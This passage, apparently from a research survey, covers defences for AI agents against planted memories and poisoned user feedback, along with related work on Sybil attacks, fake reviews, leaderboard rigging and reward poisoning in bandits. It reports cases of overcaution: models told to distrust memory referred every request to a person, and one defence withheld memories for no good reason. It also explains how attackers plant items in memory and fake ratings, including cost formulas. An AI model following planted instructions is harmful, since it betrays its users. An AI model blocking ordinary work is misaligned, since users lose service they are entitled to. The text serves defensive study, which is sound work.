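Checking each detail of an action separately allows some legitimate actions that a check on the whole context would block. Suppose an agent is paying a bill while an untrusted note in its context names a different recipient. A check on the whole context has to refuse the payment, but a finer check can take the recipient and the amount from the bill. In 13 mixed cases like this, Ouyang and Hou's finer check completed 9 of the intended actions and blocked every value supplied by the attacker, whereas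 the coarse check completed none of the actions.

### What the gates cost

Several of these experiments report no loss of usefulness. When Zhan and colleagues had a model assign labels automatically, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero and the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. But in those tasks the user had stated the necessary fact directly, and in PPMF's main tests the user had already confirmed every legitimate action. Much of what an agent usefully learns comes instead from outside sources, such as a supplier's email giving its genuine new bank details.

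*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) included such facts. Six models each ran a simulated office assistant for 60 sessions, using documents that contained 150 planted items per model. In one condition, the model could see labels marking untrusted memories, but nothing forced it to respect them. In another, the surrounding software enforced the labels and asked the user before acting on an untrusted fact. Motwani measured the drawbacks of these protections in separate runs without planted items.

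| Model | Attacks succeeding: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests done without asking: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
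| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Showing the labels gave nearly enough protection for four of the models but far too little for Llama. An operator who switches models could therefore lose that protection without noticing, unless software enforces it.

All six models reach 86% because Motwani's workload contained 15 legitimate outside facts and 105 requests with a known right answer. Each fact required one exchange with the user the first time it mattered, and 15 is 14% of 105, which leaves 86%. How often an agent has to ask therefore depends on how many outside facts it relies on, and an agent that uses the same few suppliers all year would seldom have to ask.

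Four of the models asked the user more often when they could see the labels than when software enforced them. The enforced version kept trusted and untrusted memories apart. Without that separation, the system merged the user's answer with the old untrusted note, and the answer took on the note's label and expiry date, so the model asked again. For Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges were about something the user had already explained.

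The simulated user always knew the right answer, which makes the enforced gate look better than it is. It also approved planted values 10% of the time, which accounts for the 5% of attacks that succeeded with Llama. When Motwani raised the approval rate to 50%, 15% of attacks succeeded. Real people who see ten prompts in every hundred tasks may stop reading them. The planted texts were also simple and did not adapt to the defence.

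Other designs interfere more with legitimate work. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) covers agents whose own memory updates create permissions that nobody gave. According to Motwani, filtering memories by source in that work reduced unauthorised actions but also cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%. Kwon found that an instruction to distrust memory made every model refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. All three models tested made correct decisions again when given a reliable staff directory to check against.

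Accuracy scores can miss some of the harm done by memory defences. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of these defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. One defence, which had a model discard memories that looked untrustworthy, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals, yet accuracy did not measurably change. The provenance check in the same study did no harm, but only because every message counted as the user's, so it had nothing to block.

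### Removing a source from memory

Labels also make it possible to remove planted items after the agent has saved them. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. With labels, none of the planted items that the agent had saved remained in memory, but without labels between 67% and 93% did, because the agent's notes did not record where they came from.

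Motwani did not count how many legitimate memories were removed along with the planted ones. The labels covered whole sessions, so a true fact noted in the same session as a planted one would also have been removed. Motwani reports that in *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows a poisoned memory from storage to repair, repairs often removed harmless memories along with the malicious one. Tracking lineage more finely than by session should reduce this damage, but it could miss a link between a memory and its source.

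An operator can limit the harm by hiding suspect memories before deleting them. While the memories are hidden, the operator can also suspend any skill or rule that depends on them. If the source turns out to be honest, the operator can restore the memories.

### When feedback reaches the weights

None of these labels remains after training. Each update adds the effects of every record in a batch to the same weights, so no individual weight comes from Ines alone or from a web page alone. Asking the model where it learned something does not help, because its answer comes from those same weights.

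An action gate still gives some protection. PPMF would require confirmation before a payment whether the idea for the payment came from a memory or from the model's training. But it would not detect that a model has learned to write insecure code or to say that wags exist, because those faults appear in ordinary answers.

The operator can keep the missing information outside the model by logging which feedback records went into each checkpoint. The log should include the records' order and weighting, and the version of the training code. If an account later proves dishonest, the operator can then find the last checkpoint trained without that account's ratings.

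Holding each batch back before training gives the operator time to find problems. If Ines reports on Friday that someone stole her key, a two-day delay would keep Thursday's forged ratings out of the model. But the delay also makes the feedback staler. If a new version is released every five hours, ratings held for one day concern a version about five releases old. An operator could reserve the delay for new accounts and for feedback that would affect many users.

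Rolling back to the last clean checkpoint also discards the honest feedback received since then, and at Cursor's pace, a week includes more than 30 releases. Retraining from that checkpoint without the dishonest account's ratings recovers some of that feedback, but does not recreate the model that would have existed without the attack. The remaining ratings were given to answers from versions the attack had already influenced, and an uninfluenced model would have given other answers and received other ratings.

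Feedback is easier to remove if each customer's feedback trains only that customer's model, or a small add-on to a shared model, because deleting the model or add-on removes the feedback completely. However, learning is slower with this approach, as in the OpenClaw-RL simulations.

Sometimes the operator knows that the model gives a bad answer but not which records taught it. Calculus offers an estimate. Training on record i changes the weights from w to w − ηgᵢ, where η is the size of the step and gᵢ is the record's *gradient*, the direction in which the loss on that record rises fastest. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the bad answer. For a small step, training on the record changes that loss by about

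−η(g · gᵢ),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A negative change makes the bad answer more likely.

In a model with only two weights, a step of 0.01 and g = (2, −1), a vote with gradient (1, 0) changes the loss by −0.02, so it promotes the bad answer. A vote with gradient (1, 2) changes the loss by −0.01 × (2 − 2) = 0, so it has no effect. Most of the honest votes in the attack on Zephyr were of this second kind.

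One dishonest vote may have too little influence to stand out, but the combined influence of two hundred from the same account can be noticeable. The operator should therefore total the influence estimates by account, which is possible only if the records still identify their sources. The estimates ignore how each training step alters the effect of later ones, and they require checkpoints saved during training. An honest rater who praised a similar answer for good reasons can also score highly.

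Continued training on clean data takes less computation than retraining but is less reliable, since it weakened some of Souly and colleagues' backdoors only slowly. An operator can test how well removal works on its own system by training a copy of the model on a few hundred harmless votes for a false claim about an invented animal, confirming that the copy has learned the claim, and then trying to remove it. A second copy, not trained on those votes, would show how the model should behave after complete removal.

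## Fake raters in recommender and reputation systems

Removing a dishonest account's ratings achieves little if the same person has opened 40 others. File-sharing networks, online shops and review sites have faced this problem for more than twenty years. Researchers have proved limits on what a rating system can do when its raters' identities are unknown, and have measured how people evade sites' checks.

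### One person, many names

Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which gave the attack its name, considers participants who know each other only through messages on a network, with no trusted body to vouch for anyone. Two accounts can show that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two puzzles at the same time when each takes a whole computer.

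Douceur proved four limits on such tests. Suppose a service opens an account for anyone who solves a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop one minute:

- Someone with the computing power of 500 laptops can open 500 accounts.
- If the service doesn't test everybody in the same minute, one laptop can open any number of accounts, one after another.
- If the service also accepts anyone whom three existing users vouch for, three colluding users can admit as many fakes as they like.
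- If honest users test newcomers at different times, an attacker needs no accomplices. They can solve puzzles for three honest users at a time, under a new name each time, and 3,000 honest users would vouch for 1,000 names.

Without a central authority, stopping the attack would therefore require participants with nearly equal resources and a test that everyone takes at once, which no large system can arrange. A company that runs an agent is a central authority, so the result doesn't rule out a solution for it. But somebody still has to check people one by one, whether the company, a phone network or an issuer of personhood credentials. Douceur also warns that the people who build a service may rely on someone else's checks without realising it. For example, one storage system told computers apart partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed change to how computers get those addresses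 would have removed much of the system's protection.

A person can also use many names one after another, dropping each when it gets a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a game between strangers who meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two players who cheat each other earn nothing. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

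If names are permanent, players can cooperate safely because a cheater's next partner will punish the cheater. But if new names are free, a cheater can take the payoff of 2 and return as an innocent newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one accidental offence would end all cooperation.

A sturdier convention makes newcomers pay dues by letting established players cheat them. Cheating an established player then earns 1 more than cooperating would. But if the cheater takes a new name and next meets an established player, they lose 1 instead of earning 1, a difference of 2. A player who expects to stay therefore has no reason to cheat. Established players cheat honest newcomers too, which is the social cost in the title. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable pattern of behaviour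 produces much more cooperation than this one.

One alternative is an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers but keeps out those who would gain little from joining. Another is a free pseudonym that each person can get only once per community, which avoids that problem. Personhood credentials follow the same idea.

Giving little weight to ratings from new accounts works well against someone who opens a new account after each ban. It works less well against Sybils, which are many accounts controlled by one attacker, because the attacker can open 40 accounts at the same time and wait until they are no longer new.

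### How fake profiles push a product

A shop's recommender uses other people's ratings to predict how much a customer will like a product. A common method, nearest-neighbour collaborative filtering, finds the users whose past ratings most resemble the customer's and averages their ratings of the product. An attacker can exploit this by creating fake profiles that resemble many real users and give one product top marks.

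Suppose a recommender predicts Ines's rating of a new book from the ratings of her five nearest neighbours. It measures distance by adding up the differences between their ratings and hers on other books. An attacker creates three profiles that rate popular books the way most people do, and these ratings match Ines's exactly.

| Profile | Distance from Ines | Rating of the new book |
|---|---|---|
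| Three fakes | 0 | 5 each |
| Honest user 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest user 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest user 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Honest user 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Honest user 5 | 5 | 2 |

Before the attack, the prediction is the average of the five honest ratings, 2.0. Afterwards, the fakes take three of the five places, and the prediction becomes (5 + 5 + 5 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 3.8. If the shop had averaged 1,000 honest ratings with the same mean, the three fakes would have raised the result only to 2.01. Each prediction uses only a handful of people's ratings, so honest ratings from everyone else don't protect it. The same was true in the attack on Zephyr.

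People have manipulated real recommenders. Van Roy and Yan recall that in 2002 Amazon's system recommended a sex manual for gay men to people who had looked at a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist. The motive may not have been commercial, but a vendor could use the same weakness to sell more.

A recommender's vulnerability to fake ratings depends partly on its algorithm. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) show in theory and with data that nearest-neighbour methods can be highly susceptible, while two other classes, which they call linear and asymptotically linear, are relatively robust. Roughly, fake data shifts a linear method's predictions only in proportion to how much of the data is fake.

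### Trust that starts from chosen people

A system can start from a few people it already trusts and use their judgements to decide whom else to trust, and so on, instead of looking for fakes. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed such a system for file-sharing networks, where computers called peers download files from strangers, some of whom supply fake ones.

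Each peer i counts its good downloads from peer j and subtracts the bad ones. It replaces any negative result with zero, then divides by its total over all peers. The answer, cᵢⱼ, is the share of i's trust that goes to j. Since each peer's shares add up to 1, a malicious peer can't hand its friends unlimited trust. The system then repeatedly updates every peer's overall trust t:

tⱼ = (1 − a)(c₁ⱼt₁ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + apⱼ.

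The sum gives more weight to the opinions of peers who are themselves trusted. The last term sends a fixed fraction a of all trust back to a few peers chosen in advance, such as the network's designers, and pⱼ is zero for everyone else.

Suppose an attacker's fakes trust only each other, and honest peers, having received some good files from them, give them 2% of their trust. With a = 0.1, the fakes' share f of all trust settles where

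f = 0.9[f + 0.02(1 − f)],

which gives f ≈ 0.15. Without the last term, trust would flow into the group and never leave, and f would rise to 1. The number of fakes does not appear in the equation, so a thousand of them would divide the same 15% that ten would. In the simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the method reduced bad downloads even when 70% of peers belonged to a malicious group.

This protection fails if one of the chosen peers belongs to the attacker. The method also assumes that peers who supply good files are honest about other peers, which an attacker can exploit by supplying good files for a while. Finally, it needs participants who judge each other, whereas users of a coding agent judge the agent. An operator would first have to build a network of trust among users, for instance by having its own engineers check some users' ratings.

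In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that a system which ranks people by their ratings of each other needs a favoured starting point to resist fake accounts. Their result concerns symmetric rules, which Traupman describes as rules whose scores stay the same when the participants are relabelled. Suppose ten people rate one another and Ava comes top. An attacker among them creates ten fake accounts that rate one another in the same pattern. A symmetric rule gives both groups the same scores, so the fake Ava scores as high as the real one. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version, which holds even if the attacker may add only one account.

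Rules that measure trust from a chosen starting point can resist fake raters better. In one such rule, each link carries a limited amount of trust, and a person's score is the most trust that can flow to them from the starting point. If honest people have given an attacker two links that carry at most 10 each, the attacker's score can't exceed 20, however many fake raters the attacker creates and however highly they rate each other.

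If a rival's trust flows through the attacker's account, the attacker can still rise in the ranking by cutting the link, which lowers the rival's score. A rule called PathRank, which scores people by their single best path from the starting point, prevents this too. Anyone whose best path runs through the attacker already ranks below the attacker, so cutting the link doesn't improve the attacker's rank.

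### Influence that raters have to earn

Raters can also earn trust by improving the system's predictions. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises the influence limiter from their 2007 paper. Every rater starts with a small budget of influence. When a rating changes the prediction for some user, the system waits until that user rates the item, then raises the rater's budget if the change made the prediction better and lowers it if the change made it worse. The system scales down the effect of each new rating so that the harm it could do never exceeds the rater's budget.

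In a simple version, the prediction is a number from 0 (Ines will dislike the item) to 1 (she will like it), and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and her verdict. Without raters, the system predicts 0.5, so its error is 0.25. A rater called Tom always says she will like the item, which would normally move the prediction to 1. The limiter lets him move it only a fraction of that distance, equal to his budget, which starts at 0.1.

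| Item | Tom's budget | New prediction | Ines's verdict | Change in error | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.550 | Likes it | −0.048 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.574 | Likes it | −0.068 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.608 | Likes it | −0.096 | 0.312 |
| 4 | 0.312 | 0.656 | Dislikes it | +0.180 | 0.132 |

Even if Tom told the truth about the first three items only to gain influence for a lie about the fourth, he still reduced the total error over the four items by 0.032. The lie added 0.180 to the error, whereas an unlimited rating would have added 0.75. A rater who copies the prevailing opinion gains no influence, because a rating that doesn't change the prediction can't improve it. Forty fake raters therefore can't all build up budgets by repeating one good guess.

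No account can do more net harm than its starting budget. If the operator expects up to n fakes and will tolerate total damage of c, it sets each starting budget to c/n. Forty fakes with starting budgets of 0.1 each can add at most 4 to the total error over all items, whatever sequence of ratings they choose. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust, and their proof of this limit makes only mild technical assumptions about the attack.

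Honest newcomers lose influence as well. Resnick and Sami prove that the information the limiter discards from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(n/c). Preparing for 4,000 fakes instead of 40, with c still at 4, raises log(n/c) from 2.3 to 6.9, so 100 times as many fakes triples the bound. They also prove that no robust method can do fundamentally better, because an informed rater and a lucky guesser look alike until both have rated many items. A system that had to withstand unlimited fakes would have to ignore every rater. Even imperfect identity checks help by limiting the number of fakes.

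The guarantee covers only the immediate change in a prediction. An attacker might be able to post ratings that look harmless but mislead the algorithm when later ratings arrive, and Resnick and Sami leave that problem open. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) proposed another system with a strong guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions. He compares most systems in use to pre-modern cryptography, because they rely on keeping their algorithms secret, avoiding high stakes or spotting malicious users from other clues.

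### What a purchase check stops

Many sites have taken a simpler approach and accept reviews only from customers. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier estimated how much this helps by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through its site.

A hotel's quality is the same whether it is reviewed on TripAdvisor or Expedia, so the researchers looked at how its ratings differed between the two sites. They expected small independent hotels to fake reviews more than large chains, since a chain caught doing so for one hotel damages its whole brand. Independent hotels did have more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. Hotels with a nearby competitor had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia, especially when the competitor was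 independent.

The method can't identify any particular review as fake, and the two sites may attract different travellers. But a difference in travellers alone would not easily explain why the gap depends on who owns the hotel next door. The booking rule most likely works because anyone posting a fake review must first pay for a night's stay.

A seller can reduce that cost by having real customers write the reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio followed private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. The reviewer buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds them, usually through PayPal. The account, payment and delivery are genuine, so the review passes a proof-of-purchase check.

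The check still costs the seller something, but much less than the product's price. Suppose a product sells for $20, costs $6 to make and ship, and carries a $3 fee to the shop. The seller receives $17 from the sale and refunds the reviewer $20, so the review costs the seller $9, including the $6 for the product.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that buying reviews was associated with a clear but short-lived rise in a product's average rating. They used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that the manipulation had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for newer products, as disappointed buyers posted their own reviews.

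An operator that accepts ratings only from paying users of its agent has the same protection and the same weakness.

### Votes on anonymous models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one. The site combines the votes into a public ranking that AI companies follow closely. It tried to prevent biased votes by hiding the models' names, but two studies in 2025 showed that this was not enough.

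In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues identified with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer. An attacker who can do this can vote for one model whenever it appears. In an offline simulation of the leaderboard, about a thousand such votes were enough to change the ranking.

Voting only when the target model appears is slow, because Chatbot Arena had over 190 models at the time and showed two in each contest, so any given model appeared in only about 1% of contests. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues showed that votes in the other contests can also be used. The site calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can move the target up or down the ranking. If the target is just behind a rival, for example, a vote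 against the rival in any contest helps. In experiments with about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank.

Both studies used simulations and past data, so they show that the ranking was vulnerable, not that anyone had rigged it. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding logins and further tests for bots. These measures make each vote more expensive for an attacker, but they don't stop a company from asking a few hundred employees to vote for its own model, each from a real account.

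### A public registry of signed ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for a public registry where AI agents can look up one another's reputations before doing business. The registry runs on blockchains, which are shared databases where anyone can add a signed entry but can't change an old one unnoticed. Each rating is therefore permanently recorded with a verified key. The standard leaves almost everything else to others, including any check on who holds the keys.

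Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every agent registration and rating on three blockchains from the registry's launch in January 2026 until 13 May. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. The registry stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but any other account can rate it, even without having used it. The owner can therefore get round the rule by opening a second account.

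To find accounts under common control, the researchers traced the money that first funded each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Ratings without payment proof or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
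| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of funds doesn't prove a single owner, since a company might fund accounts for many separate customers. But the largest groups also behaved like software, moving through long lists of agents and giving similar scores with the same labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent up to 1,181 times. The flagged ratings raised the typical affected agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. These figures cover only agents that also had other ratings.

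*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found similar concentration among the first 10,000 agents, where one account had submitted 645 of the 980 ratings. Many ratings in that dataset record whether an agent is online, so an account with hundreds of them could be an honest monitoring service, but the registry gives no reliable way to tell whether it is.

Xiong and colleagues checked payment histories on Base directly and found that only 6.2% of reviewers had made any transfer of the type that agents there use for payments. Some of the other reviewers may have used free services, but readers of the registry can't distinguish them from people who never tried the agent.

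Manipulation is cheap partly because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average with almost no limit on individual scores. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 100 stops that attack but not a slower one. To raise an average of m over n ratings to a target τ, an attacker needs

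k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two to reach 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, one was enough.

The attack costs little, but the potential gain is usually small too. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, though that is still 259 times the cost of the attack. The study doesn't show that anyone lost money because of a false score. If agents start to handle larger sums, the potential gain will grow, but a rating will cost the same unless the standard changes.

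Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes:

- Use a median instead of an average.
- Limit the influence of each group of accounts with the same source of funds.
- Make raters put up a deposit that they lose if a dispute goes against them.
- Require each rating to refer to a real payment or task.

The last rule would have the same weakness as Amazon's purchase check, but to a greater degree. An agent's owner could pay the agent from a fake customer's account and keep the money, losing only the transaction fees.

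Another approach is to accept that fakes will exist and limit what they can steal. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes letting an agent pay a stranger only along links of trust with enough spare capacity. Each payment reserves capacity on every link it uses. The system restores that capacity if the buyer is satisfied and permanently removes it if not. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a group of cheats, they can lose at most $20 in total to that group, even if the cheats create thousands of identities. In tests with up to 10,000 fakes, losses stayed within the limit.

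An attacker can also pose as a buyer and complain falsely to use up honest sellers' capacity. In AgentValve, buyers can reduce that capacity only after they have paid honest sellers and reported satisfaction. If payment routes are limited to four links, each dollar of these payments can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents. The design still depends on a set of trusted starting agents. A new seller must pay one of them a fee for its first link, similar to the dues and entry fees that Friedman and Resnick studied.

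### Where agent training differs

An agent's operator has some advantages over an open registry. The operator can require accounts, see the conversation being rated and refuse ratings from people who never used the agent. It can also keep its scoring method and its list of suspicious accounts private, which makes it harder for attackers to test their methods.

But several of these defences need many ratings of the same thing. A median protects a hotel's score because hundreds of people have rated it. In agent training, usually only one person sees a given reply, so the median is just that person's rating. An operator can group similar replies, but then a model or an engineer has to decide which replies are similar, and the attacker can choose a subject nobody else has asked about.

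The influence limiter depends on measuring what each rating changed and comparing it with a later verdict from the same person. A recommender can instantly recalculate a prediction with and without Tom's rating, but a trainer can't retrain a large model for every vote and would have to rely on rough estimates of influence. There may also be no later verdict, because Ines might never ask the agent about the subject of someone else's vote. The operator would need another source of truth, such as a test or an expert who checks a sample of ratings.

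Shoppers can also read a suspicious review and ignore it, and one who is fooled can leave a one-star review to warn others. Users of a retrained model never see the ratings that shaped its answers. If a coding agent has learned from fake ratings to leave out a security check, its programs may still run perfectly, so users have no reason to complain. A site that deletes a fake review can recalculate the score exactly, which an operator can't do with a model's weights.

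### What the law covers

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, which covers refunds for five-star reviews.

The rule defines a consumer review as one that appears on a website or platform for displaying such reviews, so it doesn't cover a thumbs-up that goes only to an agent's trainer. Someone who bought thousands of such ratings might still break the general US ban on deceptive business practices.

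The EU has had similar bans since May 2022, when changes to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive took effect. Businesses may not submit false consumer reviews or commission others to do so. A site that shows reviews must tell people whether and how it makes sure that the reviews come from real customers. It may not claim that they come from real customers unless it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. These rules, too, apply to reviews that consumers can read.

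Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data. The article doesn't prescribe signatures, account checks or any other method of authenticating feedback.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so it would not usually cover an ordinary coding assistant. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. A provider must therefore check which date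 now applies to its type of system.

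## How many rewards must be verified

An operator that can't check every rating has to decide how many to check. Mathematicians have exact answers for the *bandit problem*, in which a learner much simpler than a language model chooses repeatedly from a short, fixed list of options. Each option gives a random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed average that the learner doesn't know. The learner has to try every option to find the best one, but it loses reward, on average, each time it tries a worse one. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with choosing the best option every time.

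A standard method is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. In round t it chooses the option i with the highest value of

(average reward observed from i) + √(8 log t / Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of times it has already chosen i and log is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when UCB chooses the option and slowly grows while UCB neglects it, so UCB occasionally goes back to an option that looked bad, in case the early rewards were unlucky.

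### How few false rewards it takes

Suppose a coding agent picks one of two software libraries for each of a million tasks. Users' ratings average 0.9 for library A and 0.4 for library B. An attacker intercepts the ratings before the agent learns from them, changes every rating for A to 0, and leaves B's alone. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) analysed this attack in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*.

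A's observed average is 0, so only its bonus counts. After a million rounds, 8 log t is 110.5. UCB has chosen B almost every time, so B's bonus is about √(110.5 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.01 and its total is 0.41. UCB returns to A only while

√(110.5 / N_A) > 0.41, or N_A < 110.5 / 0.41² ≈ 660.

The attacker therefore needs roughly 660 false rewards. In nearly all the remaining rounds, the agent uses the worse library and loses 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, so its total regret is about 500,000. Without the attack, its regret would be about 210 by the same calculation.

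| Rounds | False rewards needed | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 310 | 3.1% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 660 | 0.07% |
| 10,000,000 | 790 | 0.008% |

The attack needs few false rewards because UCB is efficient. An efficient learner soon stops choosing an option that seems to give no reward, and the attacker has to act only when the learner chooses it. Rangi and colleagues prove that the attack works against any learner whose regret normally grows in proportion to log T, the best achievable rate over T rounds, and that the expected number of false rewards it needs also grows only in proportion to log T.

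An attacker can't defeat UCB if the total amount of falsification grows more slowly than log T, because UCB's regret then remains a vanishing fraction of T. The proof relies on UCB's bonus, which in a long enough run makes it choose every option at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives. True rewards from A therefore keep arriving and outweigh a few false ones. In the example, that minimum is only 13 choices, so the proof establishes how the required falsification grows but not the figure of 660.

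### Buying the truth

Rangi and colleagues then let the learner request a verified reward, the true reward of the option it has just chosen, perhaps through a secure channel or an audit. Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward during an exploration phase until it is confident which option is best. It then commits to that option and ignores all later rewards, so false ones can't change its choice.

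The number of checks depends on the gap Δ between the options' averages. If the learner knew Δ in advance, a standard bound on the error of averages shows that

n = 2 log T / Δ²

verified rewards from each option would keep the chance of picking the wrong one below 1/T. For the two libraries, n is 27.6 / 0.25, or 111 after rounding up. So 222 verified ratings protect a million rounds, even if the attacker falsifies every other rating. Finding the better library costs about 55 in regret.

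Secure-ETC isn't given the gap, so it needs more checks than this, but their expected number still grows only with log T. Rangi and colleagues prove that this growth rate is optimal, since no learner can keep regret at the best rate if its number of checks grows more slowly. The constants can be large, though. Their second method, Secure-UCB, avoids a separate exploration phase by checking an option until it has about 1,200 log T / Δ² verified rewards. In the library example, it requires at least 66,000 checks on A.

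Any method needs many verified ratings to resolve a narrow gap. If the libraries' averages differed by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the simple calculation would give about 22,100 verified ratings instead of 222.

### Why a fixed budget changes the result

Another theorem in the same paper seems to contradict this. If a learner can verify at most B rewards and the attacker can falsify the rest, there is a problem with K options on which the learner's regret is at least proportional to T√(K/B). Full recovery is therefore impossible unless B grows as fast as T.

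The first result takes the gap between the options as fixed and lets the learner make as many checks as that gap requires. The second fixes the budget of checks first, then constructs a problem whose gap is too small for that budget. In this problem, one option gives a reward of 1 slightly more than half the time, the others do so exactly half the time, and the attacker replaces every unverified reward with a coin toss.

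With two options and a budget of 222 checks, the proof uses a gap of 0.024 between the options. After 111 checks of each, the learner would still pick the wrong one about 36% of the time, for an expected loss of about 8,600 over a million rounds. It would need about 98,000 checks to identify the better option reliably. An operator with a fixed budget can therefore tell good behaviour from bad when the difference is large, but must accept that the learner will sometimes pick the worse of two nearly equal options.

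Limiting the attacker helps. Let C be the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards. Without verification, regret must be at least proportional to C in the worst case. Rangi and colleagues' third method, Secure-BARBAR, achieves regret of the order of

min(C, T/√B),

leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of options. It spends its checks early and calculates a verified average for each option. If the average of later ratings strays too far from the verified one, Secure-BARBAR pulls it back to the edge of an allowed range. More checks make the range narrower and leave the attacker less room. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, T/√B is 10,000, and halving it takes four times as many checks.

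This formula describes how the loss scales but can't predict its size. With the constants in the proof, the bound for the two libraries is more than a million, which is more than the learner could lose. The guarantee also covers only a weak attacker, who must choose the false rewards before seeing which option the learner picks. A dishonest rater is a strong attacker because they see the agent's reply before voting. For strong attackers, Rangi and colleagues outline a similar bound for when the learner knows C in advance, but leave open the case where it doesn't.

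Operators often run many copies of an agent, and all the copies can use the same verified rewards. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, proves that once the team has enough verified rewards, its regret no longer depends on the amount of corruption. The number of verified rewards needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. With two options, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, going from one agent to a thousand raises that number by about 35%. Shi also concludes that N agents can suffer N times as much damage if they share raw ratings instead of totals. This is doubtful, because an agent can add up the raw ratings and get the same totals.

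### Behaviour that false rewards cannot teach

In the library example, the attacker could falsify A's ratings without affecting what the learner believed about B. But many learners generalise from one option to another, which can limit the attacker.

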